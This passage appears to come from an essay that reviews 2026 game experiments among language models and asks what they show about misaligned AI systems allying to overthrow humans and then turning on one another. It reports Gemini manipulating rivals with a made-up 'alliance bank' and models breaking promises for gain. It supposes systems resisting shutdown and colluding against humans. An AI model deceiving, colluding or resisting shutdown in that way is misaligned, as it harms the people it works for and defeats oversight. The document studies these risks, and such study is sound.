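In 1950, John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game So Long Sucker so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. A January 2026 post, also called *So Long Sucker*, reported on 162 games, comprising 15,736 decisions, among Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

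In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67 per cent and Gemini won 9 per cent. In long games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10 per cent and Gemini won 90 per cent. Which player was strongest depended on the length of the game, which is a problem for any theory that relies on predicting which ally will come out on top. A system might be the strongest member of an alliance when it joins, then find after the alliance's victory that a partner is better at the next stage.

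Gemini manipulated its opponents partly through a fictitious "alliance bank", the closest thing in these experiments to a common treasury under one member's control. Against copies of itself, Gemini never mentioned a bank and talked of "rotation" instead, which at least fits the idea that exploitation needs unequal partners. A reader of *So Long Sucker* objected to the scoring because a board with two skilled players differs from a board with two unskilled ones. Win rates of 90, 10, 0 and 0 percent may reflect the weakness of three players more than the strength of the fourth.

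Resource games come closer to tribute, because a powerful player can gain without eliminating anyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates language-model agents drawing on a shared resource that can collapse if they take too much. The agents all decide at the same time in the equal version, but in the unequal version a dominant agent, a "boss" or a "king", sees what the others have taken and can then exploit what is left. The most powerful agent largely determined whether the resource survived.

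This resembles the Athenian case in one respect, since how the allies lived depended on the ruler's restraint. But the researchers gave the dominant agent its position, while Athens had to acquire its own from partners who might have refused. The argument about AI systems depends on that step of acquiring dominance.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that leading models readily broke public promises when it served their interests. If misaligned systems behaved the same way, they would have good reason to prefer the bargaining power Finnveden describes to any oath.

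### What the games leave out

None of these games includes humans for the AI systems to overthrow together. The players have no common enemy to beat first, so nobody can observe what happens to an alliance when its common enemy disappears. The models also pursue a goal that the researchers set, usually to win, and losing has no consequences for them outside the game. A misaligned system would have a goal that nobody chose for it, and it might care a great deal about being shut down.

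Diplomacy and So Long Sucker also have a single winner, so it makes sense for players to end any alliance by betraying their allies. Athens, by contrast, never had to eliminate Chios to win, and could collect tribute from the other allies for decades. A high rate of betrayal in these games is therefore better evidence that victors will turn on each other than that the strongest will subordinate the rest.

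A better test would give the players a common enemy and let the game continue after they had beaten it. The players could pay each other, leave the alliance and punish those who left. The game would have no fixed end and no prize for being the last surviving player. Researchers could then vary how unequal the players were and whether a beaten enemy could still shelter a defector. It would also matter whether the strongest player could replace its partners with copies of itself, because it might then never collect tribute.
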